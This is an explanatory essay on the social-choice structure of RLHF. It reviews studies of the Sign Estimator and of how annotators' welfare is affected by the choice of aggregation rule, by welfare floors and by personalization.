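The Sign Estimator instead selects the reward that orders the most compared pairs the way people chose, regardless of how far apart the two rewards are, so it is pushed toward the majority's choice on each pair. If people's utility gaps between any two responses are spread symmetrically around the average gap, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In that case the estimator finds the right order given enough data, as it does in the accuracy-and-brevity example.

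Symmetry fails when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 if the model gives a instead of b, and the other 30% lose 10. The average change is −2.3. With β = 1, people still choose a about 51% of the time, because the majority picks it in 73% of its comparisons and the minority almost never does. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of case against standard RLHF. Their Sign Estimator corrects for unequal reliability, but it follows the majority even when a minority cares much more, so it also picks a.

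The researchers tested the method on 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In place of human raters, they used 200 digital twins, which are language-model imitations of real participants in a long survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read a summary of each participant's survey responses and gave the probability that the participant would prefer each answer in a pair. The researchers then fitted a linear utility to each twin's probabilities, treated these utilities as the true ones, and simulated choices from them.

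With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41° with the Sign Estimator. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 11.6% to 8.2% in the paper's detailed results, but its main text reports a larger drop, from roughly 13% to under 8%. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between twins by the largest amount they tried, the shares were 18.2% with standard fitting and 11.2% with the Sign Estimator.

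Another baseline used annotators' identities to sort them into segments and fitted a separate reward for each segment. With two segments, it did better than standard fitting. It did worse with three or five segments than with two, and none of these versions matched the Sign Estimator.

These results are good evidence that the change in fitting helps under realistic departures from symmetry, at least for simulated users. They don't measure lost utility, because a wrongly ordered pair counts the same whether the two answers are close in quality or far apart. The twins also come from survey answers, and predicting how someone answers a survey is different from predicting which chatbot response they would prefer.

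### How one person's feedback affects the others

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, dilemmas over whom a self-driving car should save, and responses from language models. The language model data come from Community Alignment, which identifies its annotators, and the analysis included 2,387 of them.

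Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred each person's utility from their choices, since nobody in these datasets stated one. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with utility a weighted sum of the options' features. They reduced the language-model responses to 15 features. A person's welfare is how much better the trained model's choices are for them than tossing a coin between the two options, so a negative number means they would be better off with the coin.

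Write θ for the model's weights on the features, θₙ for person n's own weights and α for the difference in features between the two options. Averaging over all the decisions the model will face, person n's welfare is

$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\alpha\cdot\theta_n)\left(\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right] = \theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

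The paper calls the vector ψ the model's impact. Each person's welfare is a linear function of ψ, so a computer can find the impact with the highest average welfare, even when everyone's welfare must meet a minimum.

The same formula implies that if the decisions in training and use have the same distribution, each person's expected welfare under RLHF is what they would get if a randomly chosen annotator made each decision. When annotators never make mistakes and each is equally likely to label any pair, this is random dictatorship applied to one decision at a time.

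In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators were worse off than under a coin toss with RLHF, with random dictatorship, and even with the policy that had the highest average welfare. Guaranteeing each annotator a minimum welfare removed these losses but lowered the average, which fell further as the minimum rose.

Wojtowicz and colleagues traced this cost by comparing each person's welfare with and without another person's feedback. Under the floors, most of the cost came from the few people whom the floor protected. For example, suppose nine people gain 1 if the model chooses a over b, and a tenth loses 5. Measured against the coin, always choosing a gives the nine a welfare of 0.5 each and the tenth −2.5. If nobody may do worse than with the coin, the model can choose a at most half the time, and the nine lose their entire gain, which they would get back without the tenth person's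 feedback.

With only one decision, the floor allows no compromise. When a model makes many kinds of decision, it can favour the tenth person on questions that matter less to the others, so the others may lose less from protecting that person than they do in the example.

Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best average in all four datasets, although its worst-case loss in this setting has no limit. The worst case requires a small group whose very strong preferences oppose the weak preferences of nearly everyone else, a pattern Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find. However, Bradley–Terry fitting can't distinguish strong preferences from careful answering. Someone who feels strongly but answers carelessly looks indifferent, so the data may understate the number of people who would suffer badly.

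The losses to some annotators on Community Alignment don't contradict the defence of RLHF by Oko and colleagues, which concerns average usefulness.

### When people must share one decision

Personalization is a strong reply to the minority objection for ordinary chatbot responses. The harm in the Community Alignment experiment arises because one model serves everybody. A user who wants short answers loses nothing if another user gets long ones. In the coffee experiment, distinguishing a few groups recovered most of the loss.

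This reply depends on knowing which groups matter, because GLHF protects only the groups that developers name and can observe. It also protects each group's average, so a minority within a group can still do badly. Reaching the same accuracy for a smaller group takes proportionally more comparisons overall.

The reply doesn't apply when one outcome affects everyone. A hospital can't allocate the same kidney differently for each citizen's view of fairness, and a public rule about what an AI model may do can't vary by citizen either. Suppose three groups of equal size each value a different option at 1 and the others at 0. Separate policies can give each group its favourite, but a shared lottery gives at least one favourite a probability of 1/3 or less, so that group's distortion is at least 3. This exceeds the limit of 2.53 that GLHF can guarantee to every group in the long run when β = 5.

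For shared decisions, people therefore have to agree on how much average welfare to give up for those who lose most. It is always possible to guarantee everyone at least as much welfare as a coin toss would give them, since the coin toss itself does so, but a higher floor may not be possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow a rule that a person accepts a loss only if it benefits the others enough. The choice between such rules is political, and experiments on average utility cannot settle it.

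### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments compares RLHF and NLHF on the same people's utilities. Of the two methods, Brodkey and colleagues include only NLHF, and the other two studies include only RLHF. As of October 2026, no such comparison appears to have been published using PRISM, a dataset that links feedback on language models to individual participants. The proven advantage of NLHF over RLHF therefore has no direct support from human ratings so far.

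There also seems to be no experiment that varies metric structure. The coffee ratings would allow a first test. When simulated respondents always choose the coffee they rated higher, the training data depend only on the order of each person's ratings. An experimenter could replace the ratings with distances that preserve those orders, so that every method trains on the same choices in both versions. The losses would be on different scales, but the experimenter could still check whether the same method does best in both. The two-case rules could also be tested, since everyone rated all four coffees. With ε = 1, Pruned Plurality Veto would differ from Plurality Veto only if some coffee was the first choice of 120 or fewer of the 3,369 respondents, so a thorough test would also need options that very few people rank first.
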